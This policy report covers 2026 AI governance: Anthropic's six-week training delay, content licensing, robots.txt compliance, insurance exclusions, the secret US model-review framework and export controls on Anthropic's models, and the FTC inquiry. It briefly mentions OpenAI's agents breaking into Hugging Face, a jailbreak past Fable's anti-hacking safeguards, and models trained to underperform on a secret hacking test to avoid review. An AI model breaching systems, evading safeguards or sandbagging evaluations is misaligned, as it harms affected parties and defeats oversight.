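On 30 November, nine months after withdrawing the promise to pause, Anthropic announced that it had voluntarily delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The company wanted time to protect the weights and improve the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" when American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

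Smaller-scale research continued, which greatly reduces the effect on capabilities. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer slowdown. The group's model put the resulting delay in dangerous capabilities at a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate.

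In the same announcement, Anthropic said that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable. Lifland estimates that if the company kept this up as AI research accelerated, it would delay full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A two-week wait could therefore matter more than a six-week one, because it would apply to every new model and interrupt the process by which models help build their successors. The estimates are very uncertain, and the AI Futures Project's model depends on assumptions about how much AI speeds up research, which METR could only partly discuss in public.

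The length of the delay in capabilities is also an incomplete measure of the benefit. If Anthropic used the six weeks to fix a security flaw that could have let a foreign intelligence service steal the weights, the benefit would be large even if no capability was delayed. Nobody outside the company can yet tell whether it fixed such a flaw.

The delay is nevertheless some evidence that companies sometimes put safety before business. Anthropic announced it less than two weeks after its stock market debut, when news that a model would be late could have put off new shareholders. The delay also shows that a company can slow down without having promised to. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay, the reason for it and which work continued in the meantime, and it could shorten the delay if a rival released something better.

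### The case for private rules

A company can revise its own rules far faster than a legislature can change a law. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between 24 February and 26 May 2026, while Colorado's legislators took two years to replace one law. Developers also know things that legislators cannot easily learn, because only the developer can inspect training data for tampering, watch for dangerous requests across its whole service, or test a model before anyone else has it.

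Legislators can use developers' own rules as a starting point for laws. GovAI describes the frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Legislators who want to require a practice can point to companies that already follow it, which makes it harder to argue that the practice is impossible.

Amodei also thinks that good practice spreads through competition, which he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recounts asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies take an interest in that practice. The mechanism is plausible for publishing a report or hiring evaluators, which recruits can see and companies can do at little expense. It is weaker for giving up months of progress, and Anthropic itself explained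 in February that it could not accept that loss alone.

Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, wants to keep the speed and expertise of private rules while adding an outside check. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that government authorise private bodies to certify developers. Developers could choose to join a body, which would verify that they met a heightened standard of care. In return, they would gain protection from lawsuits over harm caused by users misusing their models. Several bodies could compete with different methods, under government oversight meant to stop them competing by being lenient.

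Suppose a criminal uses a chatbot to plan a cyberattack that costs a hospital $30 million. At present the hospital can try to sue the developer for careless safeguards. Under Ball's plan, if the developer was certified, the hospital could sue only the criminal, who may be untraceable or broke. The hospital would lose a possible payment in exchange for a lower chance of being attacked.

Certification leaves victims as a group better off only if it prevents enough harm. If misuse causes $1 billion of harm a year and courts would make developers pay a tenth of it, victims bear $900 million without certification. Certification then helps them only if it prevents more than 10% of the harm. This threshold is easy to meet when lawsuits against developers seldom succeed.

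But weak liability also makes the offer less attractive. A developer that expects to lose $5 million a year in misuse lawsuits has no reason to join if joining would cost $20 million. The scheme works best where lawsuits are already a serious threat. A developer would also gain nothing from protection against losses larger than it could ever pay. Because the protection covers only misuse by users, a developer would remain liable for what its AI agents did on their own, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

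Amodei opposes this kind of exchange. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability, and that safety needs both regulation and lawsuits. He would have developers pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Ball would reply that a company needs some reward for accepting oversight that no law requires. The two positions differ mainly on whether Congress can pass compulsory rules, which would remove the need to offer immunity in return for cooperation.

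### Why companies ask for binding law

Much of the case against leaving safety to the companies comes from insiders. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in the summer of 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argues that competition leads every frontier developer to underinvest in safety, because falling behind would hurt it too much. He thinks Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face break-in partly through luck. His move also shows how small the field of AI evaluation is, since evaluators with the necessary knowledge often come from the companies they evaluate.

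In July more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI development. The signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and several of Anthropic's founders, but no chief executives, according to *DW11's Shortform* (2026).

Amodei's November essay proposed compulsory risk assessments and a government power to block risky training runs. It also said that a federal bill should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). This was a change from the draft Anthropic had been circulating in Congress weeks earlier, which would have overridden some state laws.

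A company can want such a law for selfish reasons and still be right. If Anthropic slowed down alone, it would lose its position, but a rule that slowed every American developer equally would leave its position unchanged. Its support for a law is therefore consistent with the reason it gave for dropping its promise to pause. Backing a specific bill with the powers Amodei described would be better evidence of its sincerity, because developers can agree on the need for a law and still block each version of it.

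American law would not apply to Chinese developers, who Amodei estimates are no more than 6 to 12 months behind. He rejects a general pause partly for that reason. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days is shorter than that lead. Lifland projects that applying it to every model improvement from January 2027 would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. But Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would need an agreement with China.

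## Licences, crawler signals, insurance and foreign law

Training licences, the instructions websites publish for crawlers, insurance terms and foreign laws can all work like rules in a country whose own legislature has made none. A developer can rewrite its own safety framework whenever it likes, but these are harder to escape because others set them, and a firm may need the supplier's content, the insurer's cover or access to the foreign market.

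### Licences

Licensing starts when a copyright owner has something a developer cannot easily get elsewhere and can either withhold it or sue. The discussion site Reddit used to let crawlers collect its pages, but it began to require permission and then signed deals with OpenAI and Google, according to the UK Government. The music generator Udio signed with Universal and Warner after legal disputes with both.

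Most contracts are private, so the published sums come mainly from press reports. Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026) lists more than 40 deals with publishers, only a minority of them confirmed by both sides. Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026), which also covers other kinds of data, counted 91 by June. The Amazon figure below comes from CJR, a journalism magazine, and the Meta figure from Playwire, an advertising company.

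| Deal | Reported value |
|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI | More than $250 million over five years |
| News Corp and Meta | About $50 million a year |
| The New York Times and Amazon | $20–25 million a year |
| Wiley, an academic publisher, in several deals | $21–23 million |
| Taylor & Francis, an academic publisher, in one deal | At least $10 million |
| HarperCollins, for books whose authors agree | $5,000 a title, half of it to the author |

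News publishers made 68% of the AI licensing deals announced between March 2023 and February 2025, according to research the UK Government cites. Images accounted for 14% and academic publishing for 7%. Record companies made deals later. Publishers that license their work to one developer may still sue another. The Atlantic and Condé Nast license their work to OpenAI while suing Cohere, according to Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025).

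The largest firms on each side set the terms, and other publishers can then ask for similar prices. In the United States the deals may also change the law, because judges deciding fair use weigh how the copying affects the market for the work. In 1994 an appeals court ruled against Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles, partly because publishers already had a way to sell licences for such copying. Judges disagree about whether this reasoning extends to AI. Judge Bibas counted harm to a potential market in training data against Ross, while Judges Alsup and Chhabria refused to count lost fees for training licences.

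The licensing deals are weaker evidence of a duty to pay than they look. In many of them, developers pay for access to restricted or private archives, so a developer can sign one and still maintain that it may copy the open web without paying.

Owners of small catalogues have mostly missed out on licensing deals, as creators' groups told the UK Government. A developer can license 100,000 books from a big publisher with one contract, but would need a separate contract with each self-published author. *Pay-Per-Crawl Pricing for AI* likewise argues that bulk licences do not reach smaller publishers. A collective licence could solve this if developers were willing to buy it, and Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency is developing one for generative AI.

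### Crawler signals

Robots.txt is a text file that a website's owner places at a fixed address on the site. It lists crawlers by name and the pages each should avoid. A newspaper can use it to disallow GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, and allow OAI-SearchBot, which collects pages for OpenAI's search results.

The robots.txt format dates from 1994, when website owners tolerated crawlers because search engines sent visitors back. AI crawlers send back far fewer. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) cites measurements by Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than a fifth of the web. In mid-2026, Google's crawler fetched about five pages for each visitor it sent back. OpenAI's fetched hundreds, and Anthropic's fetched about 4,600 in late June and fewer than 2,000 in July. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in these figures because it sells tools for blocking crawlers, and its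 count misses some visits from mobile apps, but the differences between the crawlers are too large for these problems to explain.

Robots.txt cannot stop a crawler, because the crawler's operator decides whether to read the file and any program can give a false name. In August 2025 Cloudflare reported that Perplexity, an AI search company, had used undeclared crawlers to reach pages on sites that had barred its declared one. Site owners can face a bad choice even when a crawler obeys the file. Google uses one crawler for both its search engine and its AI products, so a site that blocks it to avoid the AI uses also disappears from the search results.

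*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) tested compliance by changing the robots.txt file on one busy institutional website every two weeks. Bots kept to a requested 30-second gap between pages 62% of the time. When the file banned most bots from the site, only 26% of their requests complied. OpenAI's and Anthropic's training crawlers obeyed the full ban every time, while the one run by ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, obeyed 3% of the time. The test covered a single site in early 2025 and identified bots mainly by the names they gave, so it would have missed many that gave false names.

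Later figures come mostly from TollBit, which sells paywalls for bots. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) found that 13% of AI bot requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, and Digiday reports that TollBit's figure for the fourth quarter was 30%. PPC Land (2026) reports that about 15% of the AI agents fetching pages in Europe reached forbidden ones in the first half of 2026. These agents fetch a page when a user asks a question, so that figure can't be compared with the earlier ones to show an improvement.

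Developers can also change what counts as compliance, even when a website's instructions stay the same. According to Relevant Audience's *TollBit finds 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached URLs robots.txt*, OpenAI states in its documentation that "robots.txt rules may not apply" to the bot that fetches pages for ChatGPT users, because a person started the request, while Anthropic states that all its bots comply. OpenAI's bot had obeyed the full ban in the 2025 test.

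Most site owners have given no instruction about AI. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) found that 82% of 569 startups named no AI crawler in their crawler instructions and only 3% blocked one that gathers training data. Startups want people to find them, so they have little reason to object. *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), by Zyte, a company that sells web scraping, found that 13% of the web's most visited pages blocked AI crawlers by name and another 27% blocked all bots.

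If site owners do nothing, the company that hosts or protects their sites can decide for them which crawlers to block. Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has by default blocked training crawlers and AI agents, but not search crawlers, from pages that carry advertising on every new site that joins it. Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026) announced the change. Cloudflare can refuse to deliver the page, so a developer that ignores robots.txt may still have to respect this setting. One company's default, on which publishers had no vote, therefore has more force than the web's shared standard.

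Cloudflare has also tested a system called Pay Per Crawl, in which it quotes a price to crawlers that request a page and collects the payment. The sums may be small. In an example from Chowdhury's paper, each page fetched for training costs $0.002, so a magazine with 5,000 articles would earn $10 from a developer that copied its whole archive. In July 2026 Cloudflare began moving towards paying publishers when their content appears in an answer, because it found that the number of fetches was a poor measure of value.

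The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is trying to agree on signals that any site could use. Its working group aimed for a proposed standard by August 2026, according to IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*. The 19 August draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), still carries a notice that it does not reflect consensus.

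The draft lets an owner allow or refuse two uses, AI training and search. An owner could not use it to refuse AI-written summaries, because the search category excludes them and no other category covers them. The group removed disputed wording on AI output and search from the drafts, according to its IETF minutes. The engineers thus postponed the question that most divides publishers from developers, much as British ministers did. Even with a finished standard, a crawler's operator could ignore the owner's wishes.

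### Insurance

An insurer can set conditions for businesses that no AI statute covers, because lenders, landlords and customers often insist that a business carry liability insurance. Until recently most policies did not mention AI, so it was unclear whether they covered losses caused by AI, a situation lawyers call "silent AI". In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude injuries and damage "arising out of" generative AI (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*).

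Suppose a furniture company uses a chatbot to draft assembly instructions, and the draft omits the bracket that fixes a bookcase to the wall. An employee approves it, and a bookcase falls on a child. Under an older policy with no AI exclusion, the insurer would probably defend the company and pay the claim. Under a policy with the new exclusion, it could refuse because the chatbot wrote the instructions. The company would reply that its employee's mistake caused the accident. No leading court ruling yet shows how judges will read such clauses, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

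Insurers fear losses that arrive together. An insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim, expects about $10 million in claims a year and might charge each customer $13,000. If the customers' mistakes are unrelated, the total will seldom be far from $10 million. If every customer uses the same AI model and one flaw causes all the claims, the insurer will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is the same, but $13 million in annual premiums cannot cover a $1 billion loss.

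Insurers also have little past experience on which to base prices. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which ordinary businesses that use AI barely appear.

Nobody knows how many insurers have adopted the standard exclusions. American regulators have approved more than 80% of the exclusion forms filed by insurers, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), but approval alone does not add an exclusion to a policy. Meanwhile, some insurers have begun to sell cover for AI losses. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI risks with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Among the pairings where insurers had taken a visible position, 53% promised cover, 28% were unclear and 20% were exclusions. The paper relies largely on marketing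 material, so 53% is presented as an upper limit.

A business whose insurance excludes AI losses can buy separate cover, ask its AI supplier to bear the loss, keep AI out of risky work or carry the risk itself. Many may be carrying the risk without knowing it. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, warns brokers that most of their clients have not checked whether they are covered.

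Separate insurance cover can work almost like regulation. One specialist, AIUC, links cover of up to $50 million to an audit. Leung and colleagues also found that insurers covering employment claims ask for documented controls on bias. A Colorado employer that no longer has to assess its recruitment software each year may therefore still have to show its insurer that it checks for discrimination. Marta, whom that software rejected, would have no right to see the results of those checks.

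Insurers can influence only the risks they agree to cover. An insurer that excludes AI sets no conditions on its use and gains no experience of the losses, which is why *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls exclusion a market exit. Catastrophic risks are even harder for insurers to influence. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers expected existing policies to respond to most of the AI harms seen so far, but not to catastrophic ones. Exclusions added since then may have made their expectation about existing harms too optimistic. An insurer's incentive to prevent a disaster is also limited to what the policy would pay, just as a developer's is limited to the value of what it owns.

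### Foreign law

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models sold in the EU, wherever developers trained them. The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help companies comply, with chapters on transparency, copyright and safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

Under the copyright chapter, signatories promise to use crawlers that follow robots.txt and to respect refusals embedded in individual files. A signatory in San Francisco therefore makes a commitment about crawling for the sake of the European market that neither Congress nor the British Parliament has required. The UK Government expects developers to use the same technical measures in every country, which would also benefit British copyright owners, but it gives no measurements to support this.

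Whether a firm applies a foreign rule everywhere depends on how easily it can treat that region separately. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the worldwide spread of European rules the "Brussels effect" and argues that it requires a large market and a product that is expensive to make in two versions. Suppose respecting European opt-outs worldwide would cost a developer $30 million in lost quality, while building a second model for Europe would cost $200 million and leaving Europe would cost $500 million in profit. The developer will respect the opt-outs everywhere. If the rule instead requires a label on AI-generated images, and the developer can add it only for European users for $2 million, people elsewhere will probably not see the label.

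A developer can also keep a product out of a region. In 2024 Meta, citing regulatory uncertainty, did not let companies and developers based in the EU use the Llama models that handle images as well as text. Apple delayed its AI features in the EU until the following spring, citing the bloc's competition rules for digital markets. Rules about training are therefore likely either to spread widely or to leave the region without some products, while rules about what users see can stay local.

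Countries that rely on this effect have no say in the rule. If the EU weakened the copyright chapter, British illustrators would lose whatever protection it had given them without any vote in Britain.

### From practice to statute

Courts sometimes turn a common practice into a legal standard. A judge deciding whether a company took reasonable care can look at what careful competitors do, so skipping an insurer's audit that those competitors undergo could become evidence against a company. But common practice is not conclusive. In 1932 an American appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios, although few owners supplied radios at the time.

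Legislators can adopt a practice too. In its code, the Commission chose robots.txt, an existing convention, as one way for copyright owners to use the EU's opt-out. It has also consulted on which other signals to recognise and commissioned a study of a central register of opt-outs. British ministers suggested that if they created a narrower copyright exception, following good technical practice could help a developer show that it had obtained works lawfully. The companies that shape the signals today may therefore be shaping part of a later statute.

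The UK Government plans to watch the licensing market and not to intervene "at this stage". Industry deadlock does not explain that choice, because both the creative industries and AI companies had asked it not to legislate on licensing itself. Copyright owners wanted a duty of disclosure instead, but ministers chose to develop best practice on it and to study past deals while respecting their confidentiality.

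The plan has two weaknesses. The size of the market depends partly on law that ministers have yet to settle, so low prices might reflect the government's delay and be a poor guide to what the works are worth. And most publicly known deals involve large publishers, so a growing total could persuade ministers that licensing works while most illustrators still have no offer. Ministers would learn more about that problem from a survey of owners who tried and failed to sell a licence than from another count of deals.

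## Government action without a statute

British ministers chose to watch the licensing market. The Trump administration also opposed a new AI statute, but in June 2026 it began to intervene in the release of frontier models using powers that Congress had granted for other purposes, an approach Hacker calls conversion.

### A voluntary review

President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, on 2 June, about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos. He had postponed the signing on 21 May over worries about American competitiveness, and the final text allowed the government 30 days to review a model instead of 90, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers.

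A developer planning to release a model can ask the government whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides with the help of a classified test of the model's hacking ability. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and then work with officials to choose "trusted partners", who get the model before the public does. Formally, the developer may decline at every step.

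In the order, Trump ruled out using the framework to create a mandatory licence. He had little choice, because a president can direct agencies but only Congress can give them new powers. A commentary on the law and policy site Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop a permit scheme that no statute authorised.

### Withdrawing Mythos and Fable

Ten days after the signing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter under export law. It required a licence before any foreign national could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, the company's two most advanced models. This applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees living in the United States. The company could not quickly tell which customers were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

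Officials gave no specific reason in the letter, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company understood that they were worried about a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that stop Fable from helping hackers. It said the technique had found only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. If so, the withdrawal removed little danger, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and officials may have had information they did not share.

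Commerce normally uses such letters to privately tell one exporter that it needs a licence for particular sales. It has often done this for chip equipment going to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letter to Anthropic covered foreign nationals of every country, although one of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence services in listed countries such as China and Russia.

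It was also unclear whether Anthropic had exported anything. When someone in Canada asks Fable a question, Anthropic's computers work out the answer and send back text, and the user never receives the model. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce had treated such remote access as outside export controls. A bill to extend Commerce's powers to remote access was still before Congress, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out.

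Commerce's best argument is that using a model can gradually give its technology away through distillation, in which a rival asks the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with ordinary software. Engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet giving that version to a foreign national in the United States does not count as an export. By the same logic, the possibility of distillation would not make a chat an export.

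Anthropic complied without going to court, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive, The Next Web (2026) reported. On 26 June Commerce allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. According to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June after Anthropic added safeguards. Customers regained access on 1 July. The withdrawal removed most of the reason for a judge to rule on the directive, so Commerce may be able to use the same legal theory again.

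### Licensing in practice

OpenAI also changed its plans on 26 June and, at the government's request, released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying that such a process should not "become the long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

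Conner (2026), in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. He sets out the argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by his left-leaning think tank, the Center for American Progress. He accepts that no single step amounts to licensing, but says officials now determine the standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the centre-right Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion. Its author had predicted this outcome when Trump signed the order.

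An unlikely threat can change a company's plans. Suppose a new model would earn $10 million a day. Waiting 14 days for approval would cost the developer $140 million. If the developer sees a 30% chance that officials will pull the model for 60 days after an immediate launch, its expected loss from launching is $180 million, so it waits.

Anthropic says it worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, which fits poorly with Conner's view that the export controls were punishment for ignoring the government's requests. Other developers could see that the government was able to stop a release, but not what they had to do to avoid it.

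### Rules the public cannot read

Officials finished the framework on time but did not publish it. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the White House's cyber office then declined to produce the documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

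The office withheld all 30 records it found, which run to 60 pages. One is a seven-page framework dated 31 July, which it withheld under exemptions that cover classified material and internal deliberations, among other things. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list.

Officials have good reason to keep the hacking test's questions secret, because a developer that knew them could train its model to do badly on them and avoid review. But officials could still publish who decides, how long a decision takes and how a company can object. The argument that the framework belongs to internal deliberations is weaker, because large developers have read it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials largely left out open-source developers when they previewed the framework.

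Conner notes that outsiders still do not know which models the framework covers, or whether a company that joins may share its models with other governments. Sharing matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August that officials planned to exempt cheaper models that anyone can download. The exemption would help small developers, but nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it, so a check before release is more useful for these models than for Fable.

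The NSA may be doing more than the order describes. On 6 December, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, without naming his sources, that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models and had asked developers to pause work that could help break encryption. Two days later, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the NSA said it was not slowing AI and disputed reports that developers had been asked to pause work. If VandeHei is right, officials are already deciding what happens to some models the public has never heard of.

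### The consumer protection route

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has a more secure legal basis than Commerce had but less power to stop a model. Since 1938 it has been able to act against "unfair or deceptive" practices in most industries. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry that began that summer. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the subpoenas sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

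The FTC has filled a gap like this before. The United States has no general data security law, so from the early 2000s the agency treated careless security as an unfair or deceptive practice and settled with dozens of companies. The hotel group Wyndham argued that the agency had no such power, and a federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2015.

The FTC's power over deceptive and unfair practices fits AI safety less well. A deception case needs a misleading claim. If a developer promises to test every model for weapons risks and skips the tests, the FTC may have a case, but a developer can protect itself by promising less, and a model that a company uses only internally has no customers to mislead. An unfair practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. A practice that creates a 1% chance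 of a catastrophe may not meet this test, because the injury is hard to call likely.

The FTC cannot require approval before a release, and it usually cannot fine a company for a first offence under this power. Instead, it obtains an order about the company's future conduct and can seek penalties if the company breaks it.

### Discretion compared with a statute

The tools differ from one another almost as much as they differ from a statute:

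| | Export-control letter | Voluntary framework | FTC inquiry | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Takes effect on receipt | Took 60 days to design | Often takes years | Can take years to pass, but an agency can then act quickly |
| Legal basis | Disputed | Sound if companies can really refuse | Settled for false claims, less clear for catastrophic risk | Explicit |
| Published criteria | None | None | Broad standards and past cases | Usually in the law or in public rules |
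| Right of appeal | Narrow | None in the order | The company can fight the case in court | Legislators can write one in |
| Durability | Lutnick withdrew it after 18 days | Any president can revoke it | The power lasts, but priorities change | Lasts until Congress amends it |
| Room for favouritism | Wide | Wide | Some, in the choice of targets | Depends on how much discretion the law leaves |

Supporters of discretion can argue that it is faster than legislation. The administration acted within weeks of an alarming model appearing, while Congress, with several bills pending, had passed nothing by December. Officials also corrected course quickly, lifting the export controls after 18 days. The NSA has expertise that few legislators have, and it can discuss a dangerous discovery without making it public. VandeHei likens the agency's reviews to a secret regulatory regime but approves of how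 the government and the companies handled the encryption findings. Conner, one of the system's main critics, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, adds that a mandatory regime would need a government test for dangerous capability anyway. On this view, officials are developing part of a future law while Congress debates the rest.

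A statute that takes Congress years to pass can let an agency act within hours, which weakens the argument that the government must proceed without one to act quickly. In March 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX by emergency order three days after the second crash, under a statute already in force. Congress could let an official block an AI model immediately, then require written reasons within days and a hearing within weeks. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said it wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe models through a transparent statutory process.

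Companies have much weaker protection under export law. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules on court review of agencies, so a challenger generally has to show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Even a strong case may come too late, because a company that cannot sell a model for 18 days loses those sales before a judge can hear the arguments.

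Favouritism is a real risk. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its Claude models for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) ruled that this was unlawful retaliation for criticising the government. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The government was expected to fight the ruling, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

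Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the export letter may have been part of the same feud. The August ruling makes this more plausible but does not prove it, since it concerned a different department and a different law. Two facts count against a simple vendetta. OpenAI, which had signed its own contract with the Pentagon, faced restrictions on GPT-5.6 two weeks after Anthropic's letter, and Commerce lifted the export controls within the month. Nobody outside the government can establish the motive while Commerce keeps its reasons private. The public could also miss the kind of favoritism Conner imagines, in which a president blocks one company's model while clearing a rival's in which his family had invested.

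Executive action also lasts only as long as a president wants it to. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 AI order. In May 2025 his administration abandoned a four-month-old Biden rule that would have controlled exports of model weights. A developer planning a model for 2029 therefore cannot know whether anyone will review it.

Officials who can already hold up a model's release have little reason to want a law that would make them publish criteria and defend their decisions in court. Developers have had more reason to want one since June, because they now face an unpredictable federal government as well as competing state laws. But a company whose models keep getting approval may prefer a private arrangement with the White House to a law that would give its rivals the same treatment.

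## What delay costs when the risk is growing

While officials in Washington improvised, legislators left most contested AI rules pending for a year or more. How harmful the delay is depends on how fast the risk grows, what anyone learns in the meantime and whether the damage can be undone.

Economists have written more about when to adopt a risky technology than about when to regulate it. Uncertainty can justify delaying adoption without justifying a delay in regulation, because people may keep adopting the technology while the regulator waits. If a health service waits a year before buying a diagnostic tool, its patients don't face the tool's errors that year, but if the regulator waits while hospitals buy the tool anyway, patients face those errors without the rule.

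### Slow adoption when damage may last

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy whose sectors can each switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors will then be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers society's estimate of the risk, so the best policy is to adopt gradually.

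In the model, a sector should switch to the new technology only when its extra output this year exceeds the expected loss from being trapped, or unable to switch back after a disaster. The numerical example assumes a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it has a 5% chance of arriving each year, and half the sectors using the technology could not switch back. The yearly chance of being trapped is therefore 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5%. In the safest sector, damage after a disaster would cancel out everything the new technology produces, so a trapped sector would lose the old technology's output for good. At the example's interest and growth rates, that loss is worth 50 years of current output. The expected loss is 0.5% of that, or a quarter of a year's output, so the new technology must produce 25% more than the old one before even this sector should switch.

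That hurdle falls as years pass without a disaster. After 20 such years, the estimated chance that one is coming drops from 20% to about 8%. If the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, the safest sector should switch after about 18 years and the most dangerous after about 40. If it improves 1.8 points faster, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster progress justifies a longer wait because damage grows with the technology's power, while a short delay gives up little compared with the very large benefits to come.

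These numbers illustrate how the model works and are not a timetable for AI. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and they stress how uncertain the values are. The result on faster progress reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefits.

The model offers little support for postponing rules. Firms bear only part of the damage, so they adopt the technology too early. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, as when a social media company profits from disinformation that harms democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing early use, or keeping the most dangerous sectors closed until the risk has fallen. Both require a rule at the start. Acemoglu and Lensman say their results support the EU's approach of setting stricter rules for "high-risk" uses, but the EU has since postponed those rules.

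### Learning from use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger simply by waiting. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) asks what changes if people discover harms only by using the technology.

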